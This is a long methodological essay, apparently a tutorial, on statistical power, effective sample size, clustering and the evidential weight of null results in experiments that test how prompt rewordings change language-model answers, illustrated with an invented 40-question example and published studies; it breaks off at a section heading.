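A model's probability of answering yes shows how close it came to giving the other answer, which a yes/no answer alone does not. Suppose the experimenter can read off this probability, and the rewording lowers it by an average of 10 percentage points, with the change having a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. With 40 questions, a paired t-test, the usual test for an average of numerical differences, would detect the drop about 87% of the time.

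The average shift is still 10 points, but a yes/no answer can only stay the same or flip completely, so the shifts have a standard deviation of 44 points, more than twice the noise in the earlier case. This extra noise is also why the probability-based measures in the simulations by Yang, Levy and colleagues detected effects that the flip rate missed.

The 87% assumes that the rewording causes a moderate shift spread over many questions. If it instead moves a few questions from a near-certain yes to a near-certain no and leaves the others unchanged, using the probabilities gains little over using the answers alone. I expect rewordings to produce both patterns, so it is worth checking the probabilities in a pilot run before relying on the 87%.

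### Power by simulation

Even a slightly complicated experiment may have no ready formula for its power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation instead. The experimenter writes a short program that generates artificial data with the assumed effect built in, runs the planned test on them and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction.

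For the 40-question experiment, the program would give each question a 15% chance of changing to no, a 5% chance of changing to yes and an 80% chance of staying the same. It would then apply the exact McNemar test to the 40 pairs. About 1,720 of 10,000 runs should be significant, which agrees with the sum above. The same program can handle questions of unequal difficulty or several answers to each prompt, if the experimenter can specify how those answers are generated.

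The hard part of estimating power is choosing the assumptions. Card and colleagues suggest taking them from a separate validation set, from past results in the literature or, failing both, from mid-range default values. They checked the first option on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark whose organisers had scored 143 successive submissions on both validation and test questions. Based on the validation questions, 19 submissions improved on the previous best result by enough for an estimated power of at least 80%. On the test questions, 14 of the 19 (74%) were significantly better, which roughly matches the forecast, though 19 cases is a small sample.

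That check used a benchmark with thousands of questions. A pilot with a few dozen would give a very noisy estimate of the effect, and researchers tend to follow up on the pilots with exciting results. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that planning from such estimates leads to studies that are too small. They also object to planning around the smallest effect that would matter, the other common choice, because the true effect may be smaller.

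That second objection applies to a researcher who hopes to find an effect, but much less to one who wants to show that a wording doesn't matter, because missing an effect too small to matter does no harm. For that purpose, the smallest effect that matters is the right one to use in the calculation.

### An early count of underpowered comparisons

*NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a toolkit for comparing language software, described power analysis as still rare in the field, although psychologists and medical researchers considered it good practice. The toolkit could calculate power but did not include the McNemar test.

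In the same year, Card and colleagues collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers that used GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test questions. Card and colleagues predicted that 46% of the comparisons had at least 80% power, and that about 51% would have been significant.

These are predictions, not measurements. Card and colleagues usually didn't have both models' answers, so they estimated how often the two would agree from a regression on ten other models. The comparisons on the smallest test sets look weak all the same:

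| Test set | Questions | Improvement needed for 80% power (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |

So even a test with more than 1,700 questions could be too small to detect the differences that researchers were claiming. The number of questions needed depends on the size of the effect. Forty questions are too few to detect a shift of 10 points reliably, and far too few for a shift of one point.

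Experiments that used human ratings of generated text had similarly low power. Among 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. In the most common design, three people rated each of 100 items. With the variation typical of the datasets Card and colleagues examined, this design had adequate power only if the two systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

### Significant results exaggerate the effect

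Low power also makes significant results overstate the effect. With 40 questions, a result is significant on the exact test only if there are at least six more changes in one direction than in the other, a net shift of 15 points. If the true shift is 10 points, every significant result overstates it by at least half. The average observed shift across all significant outcomes in the power calculation is 20 points, twice the true shift.

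Rewordings A to D, the four significant results in the invented experiment, had net shifts of between 15 and 22.5 points. The results would look the same if each true shift were 10 points, so the experimenter should expect the estimates to shrink in a repeat with more questions.

Gelman and Carlin call a significant result that overestimates the true effect a type M error, for magnitude, and one in the wrong direction a type S error, for sign. Their exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. For normally distributed estimates with 80% power, the ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and sign errors become a problem below about 10%. Card and colleagues give the example of two models that disagree on 10% of questions and truly differ by 2 points. With 500 questions, the power is about 25% and significant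 results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

In the 40-question example, when the true shift is 10 points, fewer than one significant result in 2,000 has the wrong sign. Such errors are more common when the effect is smaller. If the rewording turns 11% of answers to no and 9% to yes, a true shift of 2 points, the test is significant only 2.3% of the time. Nearly a fifth of those significant results point towards yes, the wrong direction, and every significant result exaggerates the size of the effect by a factor of at least 7.5.

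Gelman and Carlin developed the idea while studying a real case of this kind. A study of 2,972 people had reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Known influences on the sex ratio at birth mostly shift it by about one point or less. Even if the true difference were one point, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

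Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls type S errors conceptually incoherent and would rather teach researchers about critical effect sizes, the smallest observed effects that can be statistically significant. The post includes a reply from Gelman, who still recommends regular use of both type S and type M errors and thinks researchers should do some design analysis before almost any study.

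The disagreement matters less for small prompt experiments than it may seem. The 15-point minimum is a critical effect size, which experimenters can calculate without guessing the true effect. But it doesn't measure how large the exaggeration is, and estimating that requires a guess about the true effect.

### Where normal approximations break down

Many researchers report a net shift with a simple 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For rewording E, which changed five answers to no and none to yes, the estimate is 12.5 points and the standard error is

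$$\sqrt{\frac{0.125 - 0.125^2}{40}} \approx 0.052,$$

or 5.2 points. The interval runs from about 2 to 23 points and excludes zero, even though the exact test gives p = 0.0625. E is a borderline case, so this alone wouldn't condemn the simple interval.

The simple interval fails more clearly when four answers change, all in the same direction. It runs from 0.7 to 19.3 points and again excludes zero, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The interval is even worse for rewording H, which changed no answers. The standard error is then zero and the interval runs from zero to zero, which would mean that 40 questions were enough to prove the wording never matters.

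The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal distribution, but eight changed answers are not many. The interval's width is also estimated from those same few changes, so the interval is too narrow when an experiment happens to produce only a handful of them, all in one direction. With a flip rate of 20% and no true shift, the simple interval for 40 questions wrongly excludes zero 7.2% of the time, instead of 5%.

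Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), used simulations to test how often different kinds of interval contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 artificial sets of results for each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did poorly.

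For a single proportion, such as accuracy or a flip rate, they recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval still uses a normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the proportion instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed proportion is zero. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every proportion as equally plausible and updates on the data. For H's flip rate, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 8.8% and the Bayesian one from 0.1% to 8.6%, both close to the exact interval. Either is much better than an interval from zero to zero, and both can be computed in a few lines of code.

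Bowyer and colleagues also simulated pairs of models answering the same questions. Every non-Bayesian interval for the difference in accuracy performed poorly with small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. To compute it, a program draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, weights each by how well it predicts the observed pairs, and takes the interval from the weighted results.

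I think this evidence is weaker for rewordings than it looks. In the main simulations, the Bayesian intervals assumed the same distribution of accuracies that had generated the data, which guarantees good coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the tests with other distributions and with fixed accuracies, and the Bayesian intervals generally still performed well. But when the two accuracies were equal, the simple paired interval had very similar coverage, and the Bayesian advantage appeared as the difference grew. Two accuracies drawn independently between 0 and 100% differ by 33 points on average, and two wordings of the same question will seldom differ by nearly that much.

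The simple interval's failures with four changes and with none can be shown by arithmetic alone, so the case against it doesn't depend on that comparison. Bowyer and colleagues don't name a number of questions above which the interval becomes safe. For paired answers, the number of changed answers matters more than the number of questions. A benchmark with 500 questions and a flip rate of 2% produces about ten changed answers, close to the eight expected from 40 questions at 20%.

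## What counts as the sample size

Collecting more answers to existing questions takes far less work than writing new questions. The experimenter with 40 questions might therefore ask each one ten times in the original wording and ten times in rewording D, collecting 400 answers to each wording but still from only 40 questions. If four of the questions happen to be unusually sensitive to the rewording, those four now supply 40 answers to each wording instead of four.

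A prompt experiment can sample questions, wordings, repeated answers and models, and its conclusion can generalize only over whichever of these it sampled. Ten answers to one question show how the model responds to that question, not how it would respond to another. If an experiment rewords forty questions in the same way and gives them to one model, it supports a claim about how that rewording affects that model on questions of the same kind.

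*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines pseudoreplication as counting non-independent observations as if they were independent. The remedy is to count units at the level where conditions vary independently. For a claim about questions in general, each question counts as one unit.

Researchers can set a rule for what counts as one unit and still not follow it in every analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, together with all its paraphrases and repeated answers, as one unit. Under this rule, the 670 scored replies in one measurement make up 52 units. The 195 replies in another make up 75 units, but the researchers acknowledge that they calculated those statistics on the replies, which gave them 2.6 times as many observations as their rule allows.

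### The design effect

The value of 400 answers depends on how similar the answers to the same question are. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if each question always gets the same answer. With *k* answers per question, the design effect is

$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average. It equals the total number of answers divided by the design effect. With 40 questions, ten answers per question and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 answers have an effective sample size of about 73. As the number of answers per question, *k*, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by ρ, which is 80 in this example.

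When comparing two wordings, the experimenter pairs each answer to the original wording with an answer to the new wording of the same question, which gives a difference of −1, 0 or 1. The relevant correlation, ρ, is between two such differences on the same question, not between two answers. The table uses the main example from the power calculation, in which 15% of answers change to no and 5% to yes. The last column gives the approximate margin of error (1.96 standard errors) for the net shift.

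| ρ between differences | Worth of 400 pairs | Limit for 40 questions | Margin of error with 400 pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | None | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 143 | 200 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 80 | 10.0 |
| 0.75 | 52 | 53 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 13.5 |

The formula applies to an average, such as the net shift, when the questions are independent, each has the same number of answers, and any two answers to the same question are equally correlated. If some questions have more answers than others, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the mean number of answers per question when the numbers vary little, or the largest to be cautious.

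The formula also assumes that the experimenter wants to generalise to other questions. If a company only cares about 40 fixed questions that its chatbot has to answer, the choice of questions adds no error. The only uncertainty then comes from the randomness of the answers, which repeating each question does average out.

Suppose the experimenter wants to generalise but treats all 400 pairs as independent. With ρ = 0.5, the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. If the rewording has no average effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 40% of the time.

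Null results have the same false precision. If 40 of the 400 answers change to yes and 40 change to no, the net shift is zero and the naive margin of error is 4.4 points, which seems to rule out a shift of five points in either direction. The correct margin is about 10 points, so the experimenter would believe that the wording has almost no net effect when the data are consistent with a substantial one.

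### Question noise and answer noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited pool of possible questions. The variance of a model's average score on *n* questions, with *K* answers to each, is then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

Here *x* is the model's long-run average score on a question, so Var(*x*) measures how much that average varies across questions. The other term is the average variance of a single answer's score around *x*. Adding questions reduces what both terms contribute to the variance of the overall mean score, while sampling more answers per question reduces only the second term's contribution.

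In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, sampling four cuts it by half, and sampling infinitely many would cut it by two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise, unless the experimenter wants to study the model at that temperature. In the same example, with yes/no answers, a temperature of zero turns every chance above 50% into certainty and every chance below 50% into zero. This removes the answer noise but triples the question part of the variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is the same as with one answer per question at the original temperature.

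For a comparison, Miller recommends pairing the scores by question. The question part of the variance then becomes

$$\omega^2 = \mathrm{Var}(x_A) + \mathrm{Var}(x_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B),$$

which is small when the same questions are hard for both models, or under both wordings. Putting this into the usual power formula, Miller calculates that with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation contains a slip, since the assumed correlation of 0.5 makes ω² equal to 1/12, not 1/9. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, slightly more favourable to repetition.

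### How much repetition helps in practice

Two sets of measurements seem to disagree about whether repetition is worthwhile. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each under two prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems were solved on all five runs or on none. The median correlation between runs was 0.74, so five answers gave little more information than one. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for the score by only 14%.

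Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated answers often makes comparisons much more powerful. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers (ρ below 0.2). For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on programming tasks, the first was about one sixth of the second (ρ roughly 0.03).

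The findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues measured one model's score, while Wang measured differences between models. A hard problem stays hard from run to run, so scores on the same problem are highly correlated. Comparing models on the same problems removes most of the effect of this shared difficulty.

Comparing two wordings on one model should work similarly. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between two halves of their answers, which allows a rough check. Each half had ten answers per condition, which implies a correlation of about 0.21 between differences based on single pairs of answers to the same question. At that value, ten answers to each wording of 40 questions would be equivalent to about 137 independent pairs, far more than the 40 questions but far fewer than the 400 pairs of answers.

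This estimate won't apply to every experiment. A model at temperature zero that nearly always repeats its answers has a ρ close to 1, so asking it again adds almost no information. A pilot run with two or three answers per wording is enough for a first estimate of ρ, though the estimate will be rough with 40 questions.

### Questions from the same source

Questions can also resemble one another. Some reading tests have several questions about each passage, and some mathematics tests have many problems made from one template by changing the names and numbers. If a rewording affects one question in such a group, it will probably affect the others too.

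Miller's solution is a clustered standard error. For a net shift with difference *d* on each question and average difference *d̄*, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where *c* runs over the groups. The deviations are added within each group before squaring, so they build up when a group shifts together and cancel when it doesn't. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error of an Anthropic model's score was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

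To allow for this, an experimenter needs to predict the effect before running the test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checks whether earlier results can be used to make that prediction. One check used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates, keeping the mix of difficulty the same, and measured how much one small model's score varied between sets.

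| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Sets whose ordinary 95% interval contained the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

Each of the four designs has 100 problems, and the ordinary interval has almost the same width in all of them. With ten templates, the interval fails to contain the target value about half the time.

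To predict the loss of precision, Qiu estimated ρ from templates based on 15 of the original questions and tested the prediction on templates based on the other 85. With the estimate of 0.74, the design effect predicts that the standard deviation for ten templates will be 2.77 times that for 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited pool of templates, but the sets of 100 used up a large share of the pool, so they overlapped and their scores varied less than predicted. Correcting for the limited pool raised the prediction to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

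The other main check used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Grouping by project mattered much less than grouping by template, with a ρ of about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

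Getting ρ from outside the experiment matters most when the experiment has few sources. Resampling whole projects, a common way to calculate clustered intervals, gave intervals that contained the target 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, with ρ taken from the earlier systems, raised this coverage to 94% or 95%.

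If the 40 questions in the invented experiment came from ten templates, four from each, and ρ were 0.74, they would provide about as much information as 12 independent questions. Qiu did not measure the correlation between shifts, which may well be lower than the correlation between scores. Qiu also gives no evidence that a ρ estimated on one model applies to another.

### Wordings as a sample

Testing one paraphrase shows the effect of that paraphrase, not of rewording in general. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counted how many distinct answers models gave to a question as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five. The number of distinct answers grew with each added paraphrase, and reversing the order of the paraphrases made almost no difference. Randomness in the answers could explain some of the growth, but one paraphrase clearly did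 not reveal all the variation.

For a claim about rewording in general, the sample size is the number of wordings. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) shows what happens when researchers use a different unit in generative surveys, where a language model plays many invented consumers (personas) and answers questions about products. In the study, each persona said whether it would buy sneakers or boots, with each product described in many paraphrases. Researchers often analyse such surveys with the sign test, which counts how many personas prefer each product, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also ranks the sizes of the preferences. Both tests treat the personas as independent.

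Helm and Priebe measured false alarms by splitting 50 paraphrases about sneakers into two halves and testing for a preference between them. With 50 personas, five paraphrases on each side and five answers to each, the sign test found a significant preference more than half the time for most of the ten models. A paraphrase that makes one persona answer less favorably tends to do the same to others, so chance differences between the two sets of paraphrases shift many personas' answers in the same direction. Adding personas makes false alarms more common. For the smallest Mistral model, the rate rose from 18% with ten personas to 54% with 50.

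The sign test can detect a real difference between the answers to the two sets of wordings, but attributing that difference to the products is a mistake. Similarly, the McNemar test on rewording D is valid for a claim about D but not for one about rewordings in general.

Helm and Priebe's alternative is a permutation test with one number per wording. For wording *j* of each product, they average the difference between the products over all personas, giving *d_j*. If the products are equivalent, each *d_j* is as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs at random many times and recalculates the overall average each time. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. The table shows the results for five of the models, with 50 personas. The false-alarm columns use five wordings with five answers each, and the power columns compare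 sneakers with boots, using 100 answers per persona for each product.

| Model | Sign test, false alarms | Permutation test, false alarms | Power, 5 wordings × 20 answers | Power, 20 wordings × 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 54% | 6% | 11% | 35% |
| Mistral 8B | 65% | 2% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 59% | 7% | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen 14B | 68% | 6% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen 32B | 56% | 4% | 29% | 90% |

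For the same number of answers, more wordings gave far more power than more repetition. But the power figures for five wordings can't be right for an exact test. With five wordings, as with five changed answers in the exact McNemar test, the p-value can't go below 0.0625, so the test needs at least six wordings to reach significance at the 5% level. Sampling the flips at random can push an estimated p-value below 0.05 by luck, but that isn't real power. This limit also contradicts Helm and Priebe's theorem that, for any fixed number of wordings, power approaches 100% as personas are added.

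The proof that the sign test fails also has a gap. In the model as printed, wording *j* shifts the answers about both products equally, so under the null hypothesis the shift cancels and the sign test is valid. The sneaker experiment is better evidence than the proof because it used different paraphrases on each side, so the shifts do not cancel.

This test isn't valid for rewordings A to H, because all eight comparisons use the same 40 original answers. If the model happened to say yes unusually often in that run, all eight rewordings would appear to shift towards no. Six of the eight net shifts are towards no and two are zero, so the test would give p = 0.031 despite this problem. A valid test would need a fresh set of original answers for each rewording, and the eight rewordings would have to be a reasonable sample of those that interest the experimenter.

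All the wordings in a sample must also be versions of the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to keep the task, the answer format and the scoring constant. It treats the model and the temperature as fixed choices whose effects researchers should report separately, because averaging over more questions or wordings does not remove those effects. In the survey experiment, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model preferred sneakers, while the Qwen model of the same size preferred boots.

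### Three runs instead of thousands of puzzles

Researchers can also lose power by choosing too large a unit and averaging over their pairs. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles in which they had to sort a list by swapping neighbouring items. In one comparison, adding an instruction that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. They then ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out effects larger than their chosen margin of 5 points, and concluded that the results were consistent with equivalence.

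Each model attempted 5,000 puzzles per condition, but the test used only the average score from each of three runs. Three paired differences give so little information about their variability that the 95% interval from a t-test extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of about two. GPT-4o improved by 0.8 points with p = 0.38, which implies a margin of error of about 3.1 points if the test was a paired t-test. Comparing answers puzzle by puzzle would give a margin of about 1.2 points with 5,000 puzzles, if 20% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The reported scores cover only the harder puzzles, but even 2,000 of those would give a margin of about 2 points.

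The three runs are also the wrong sample for a claim about puzzles in general. They used the same puzzles at temperature zero, so they differ only because of leftover randomness in the servers and hardware, as Guo and colleagues explain. The variation between them measures how much the score would change on a rerun, not on a new set of puzzles.

Guo and colleagues call their equivalence claim suggestive and say that a McNemar or permutation test on the 5,000 individual puzzles would have been the stronger design. The test would have required no additional model calls, but they couldn't run it because they had saved the results for each condition without linking the two results for each puzzle.

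## What a non-significant result is worth as evidence

The usual argument from a null result is that the rewording probably doesn't matter, because if it did, the test would probably have given a significant result.

With 40 questions, a test is unlikely to detect most effects that a researcher would care about. Even if a rewording changes 15% of answers to no and 5% to yes, a net shift of 10 points, the result is significant only 17% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore very weak evidence against an effect of this size.

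Adding more questions would increase the test's power, but it could still miss a real effect for other reasons. If the model already answers no to nearly every question, a rewording that pushes it towards no can change very few answers. The McNemar test also misses changes that cancel out, as when equal numbers of answers switch from yes to no and from no to yes, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence that individual answers stayed the same.

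Even when the first premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Suppose earlier work makes the experimenter 95% sure that a rewording causes a 10-point shift, and a new test with 80% power gives a null result. The shift is then still 80% probable. The null result lowers the probability of the shift, but the final probability also depends on how probable the shift was before the test.

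### The likelihood ratio of a null result

The strength of the evidence is the probability of a null result if there is no shift, divided by its probability if there is a shift of the stated size:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\text{power}}.$$

Here α is the test's actual false-alarm rate. For the exact test on 40 questions, it is 1.9% when 20% of answers flip, so the ratio is 0.981/0.828, or about 1.2 to 1 in favour of no shift. The other rows of the table use a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column gives the probability of no shift after a null result, assuming even prior odds and only two possibilities, no shift or the shift used in the power calculation.

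| Power | Likelihood ratio for no shift | Probability of no shift afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (the 40 questions) | 1.2 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |

At 80% power, which most researchers aim for, a null result is moderate evidence of absence. A null result needs 95% power to be as convincing as many people assume all null results are.

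The ratio also depends on the size of the shift that the null result is weighed against. If 20% of answers again flip, the 40-question test has a power of about 5% to detect a 5-point shift, and a null result favours no shift by only 1.03 to 1. For a 20-point shift, where every flip is from yes to no, the power is 84% and the ratio is about 6 to 1. A null result is therefore decent evidence against a 20-point shift but almost none against a 5-point shift.

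A significant result from the same test is much stronger evidence. It occurs 17.2% of the time with the 10-point shift and 1.9% of the time without one, so it favours the shift by about 9 to 1. A small test can give fairly good evidence for an effect on the rare occasions when it finds one, but its null results are very weak evidence that there is no effect.

Counting null results doesn't help much. If eight experimenters each tested the same rewording on 40 new questions and all got null results, the ratios would multiply to about 3.9 to 1, less than a single null result at 80% power. If they pooled their 320 questions into one test, the power would be above 95% and a null result would be worth more than 19 to 1. (The eight null results would have to concern one rewording. Null results for eight different rewordings are evidence about eight different effects.)

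### Absence of evidence

Altman and Bland (1995) gave the standard warning in a short note for doctors, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to calling a clinical trial with a non-significant result "negative", since such a trial has usually only failed to find evidence of a difference. In one of their examples, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks had significant results, but together the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

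A null result gives some evidence of absence whenever the test's power exceeds its false-alarm rate. In such a test, a significant result is more probable when an effect exists. The probabilities of a significant result and a null result add up to one, so a null result must be less probable when an effect exists. The title "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong if taken literally.

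The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) made this point in *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence*, using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. One of his examples is the search for a fossil intermediate between two living species. If finding one would be evidence that the species have a common ancestor, then not finding one is evidence that they don't, but it may be very weak because most organisms leave no fossils.

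The objection is right that a non-significant result favors the absence of an effect, but it does so by only 1.2 to 1. Altman and Bland were warning readers about trials that were too small, and for those trials the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is very nearly true.

### What the counts add

The ratio of 1.2 applies to someone who knows only that the result was not significant. The experimenter also knows how many answers changed and in which direction, and those counts can be much stronger evidence.

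Compare two hypotheses that both put the flip rate at 20%. Under the 10-point shift, an answer changes to no with probability 0.15 and to yes with probability 0.05. Under no shift, both probabilities are 0.10. Each change to no is therefore 1.5 times as probable under the shift, each change to yes is half as probable, and unchanged answers are equally probable under both. With *b* changes to no and *c* changes to yes,

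$$\frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{10-point shift})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no shift})} = 1.5^{\,b} \times 0.5^{\,c}.$$

For rewording E, with five changes to "no", the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1 in favour of a shift. For F, with four changes in each direction, it is 0.32, or 3.2 to 1 in favour of no shift.

This calculation assumes that the experimenter was interested in a shift towards no before seeing the data. If a shift towards yes would have been equally interesting, the fair comparison averages the two directions. The last column does this. (Averaging over several alternatives in this way gives a Bayes factor.)

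| Rewording | Changes to no and yes | Exact p | Against 10 points towards no | Against 10 points in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 and 0 | 0.031 | 11.4 to 1 for the shift | 5.7 to 1 for the shift |
| E | 5 and 0 | 0.0625 | 7.6 to 1 for the shift | 3.8 to 1 for the shift |
| F | 4 and 4 | 1 | 3.2 to 1 for no shift | 3.2 to 1 for no shift |
| G | 3 and 1 | 0.625 | 1.7 to 1 for the shift | 1.1 to 1 for no shift |
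| H | 0 and 0 | 1 | Even | Even |

Every result except C is non-significant, but E is still evidence for an effect. An experimenter who reports E as "no effect of wording" draws the opposite conclusion from the one the data favour. This is consistent with the figure of 1.2 to 1 in favour of no shift, because that figure covers all non-significant outcomes together, from balanced splits like F's to lopsided ones like E's.

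The even odds for H are misleading because both hypotheses fit the data very poorly. If 20% of answers changed in the long run, a set of 40 with no changes would occur about once in 7,500 experiments. A net shift of 10 points requires at least 10% of answers to change, and even at that rate, all 40 would stay the same only 1.5% of the time. If the rewording changes just 1% of answers, all 40 stay the same 67% of the time. The result is about 45 times as likely at the 1% rate as at the 10% rate, so H is good evidence that the shift is smaller than 10 points. F is much weaker evidence, even though it has the same p-value.

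### Severity

*Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, sets out a different standard. Data support a claim only if the test had a good chance of showing the claim to be false if it was false. For a null result, the experimenter states a claim such as "the net shift towards no is less than 10 points" and asks how often a true shift of 10 points would have produced a larger observed shift than the one in the data. The claim has passed a severe test if this would nearly always happen.

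If 15% of answers change to no and 5% change to yes, as before, an experiment with 40 questions has about a 90% chance of showing more changes to no than to yes. In F the changes balanced, so the claim that the shift is less than 10 points has a severity of about 90%. For G, which had two more changes to no than to yes, the severity is about 71%, and for E it is about 29%. The power is 17% for all three, because power depends on the threshold for significance and not on how far below it the result fell. Severity also depends on the claim. For F, the claim that the shift towards no is less than 5 points has a severity of only about 70%.

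On these examples, the likelihood ratios and the severities rank the rewordings in the same order, but Mayo does not accept likelihood ratios as a measure of evidence, mainly because they don't take into account how the experimenter arrived at the hypotheses. After seeing E's five changes, the experimenter could propose that this rewording only ever changes answers to no. Given that five answers changed, all five are then certain to change to no, compared with a 1 in 32 chance if changes are equally likely to go either way. This gives a likelihood ratio of 32 to 1, but the experimenter could find a well-fitting hypothesis of this kind for nearly any set of random changes.

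A defender of the law of likelihood can reply that the ratio correctly compares those two hypotheses, and that a hypothesis invented to fit the data may have been implausible to begin with. Researchers don't need to settle this dispute to interpret a prompt experiment. They can't tailor the hypothesis to the data if they fix the smallest shift that matters, here 10 points, before seeing the answers.

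### One significant result and one null result

The results for rewordings C and E differ by one answer, so they don't justify reporting that the model is sensitive to C and robust to E, even though C's result was significant and E's was not.

Testing whether C and E have different effects requires comparing them directly. C changed six answers to no and E changed five, and neither changed any to yes. If they changed entirely different questions, the answers under C and E differ on 11 questions, split six to five. If E's five are all among C's six, the answers differ on one question. The exact test gives a p-value of 1 in both cases and for every overlap in between.

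Gelman and Stern (2006) stated the general point in their title, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. They imagined two independent studies with estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second is far from significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is not significant.

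Even a large gap between two rewordings' p-values may not mean that their effects differ significantly. Rewording A changed nine answers to no (p = 0.0039), while G changed three to no and one to yes (p = 0.625). If G's three changes to no are on questions that A left alone, the answers under A and G differ on 13 questions, split ten to three, and p = 0.092. If all three are on questions that A also changed, the split is seven to none and p = 0.016. The difference between A and G is significant only if at least two of the three overlap, and we can't tell whether they do from the two separate p-values.

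This mistake is easy to make in prompt experiments because they often cover several models. "The small model is sensitive to the wording and the large one isn't" is a claim about a difference between models, so it needs a test of that difference.

### Three null results in one study

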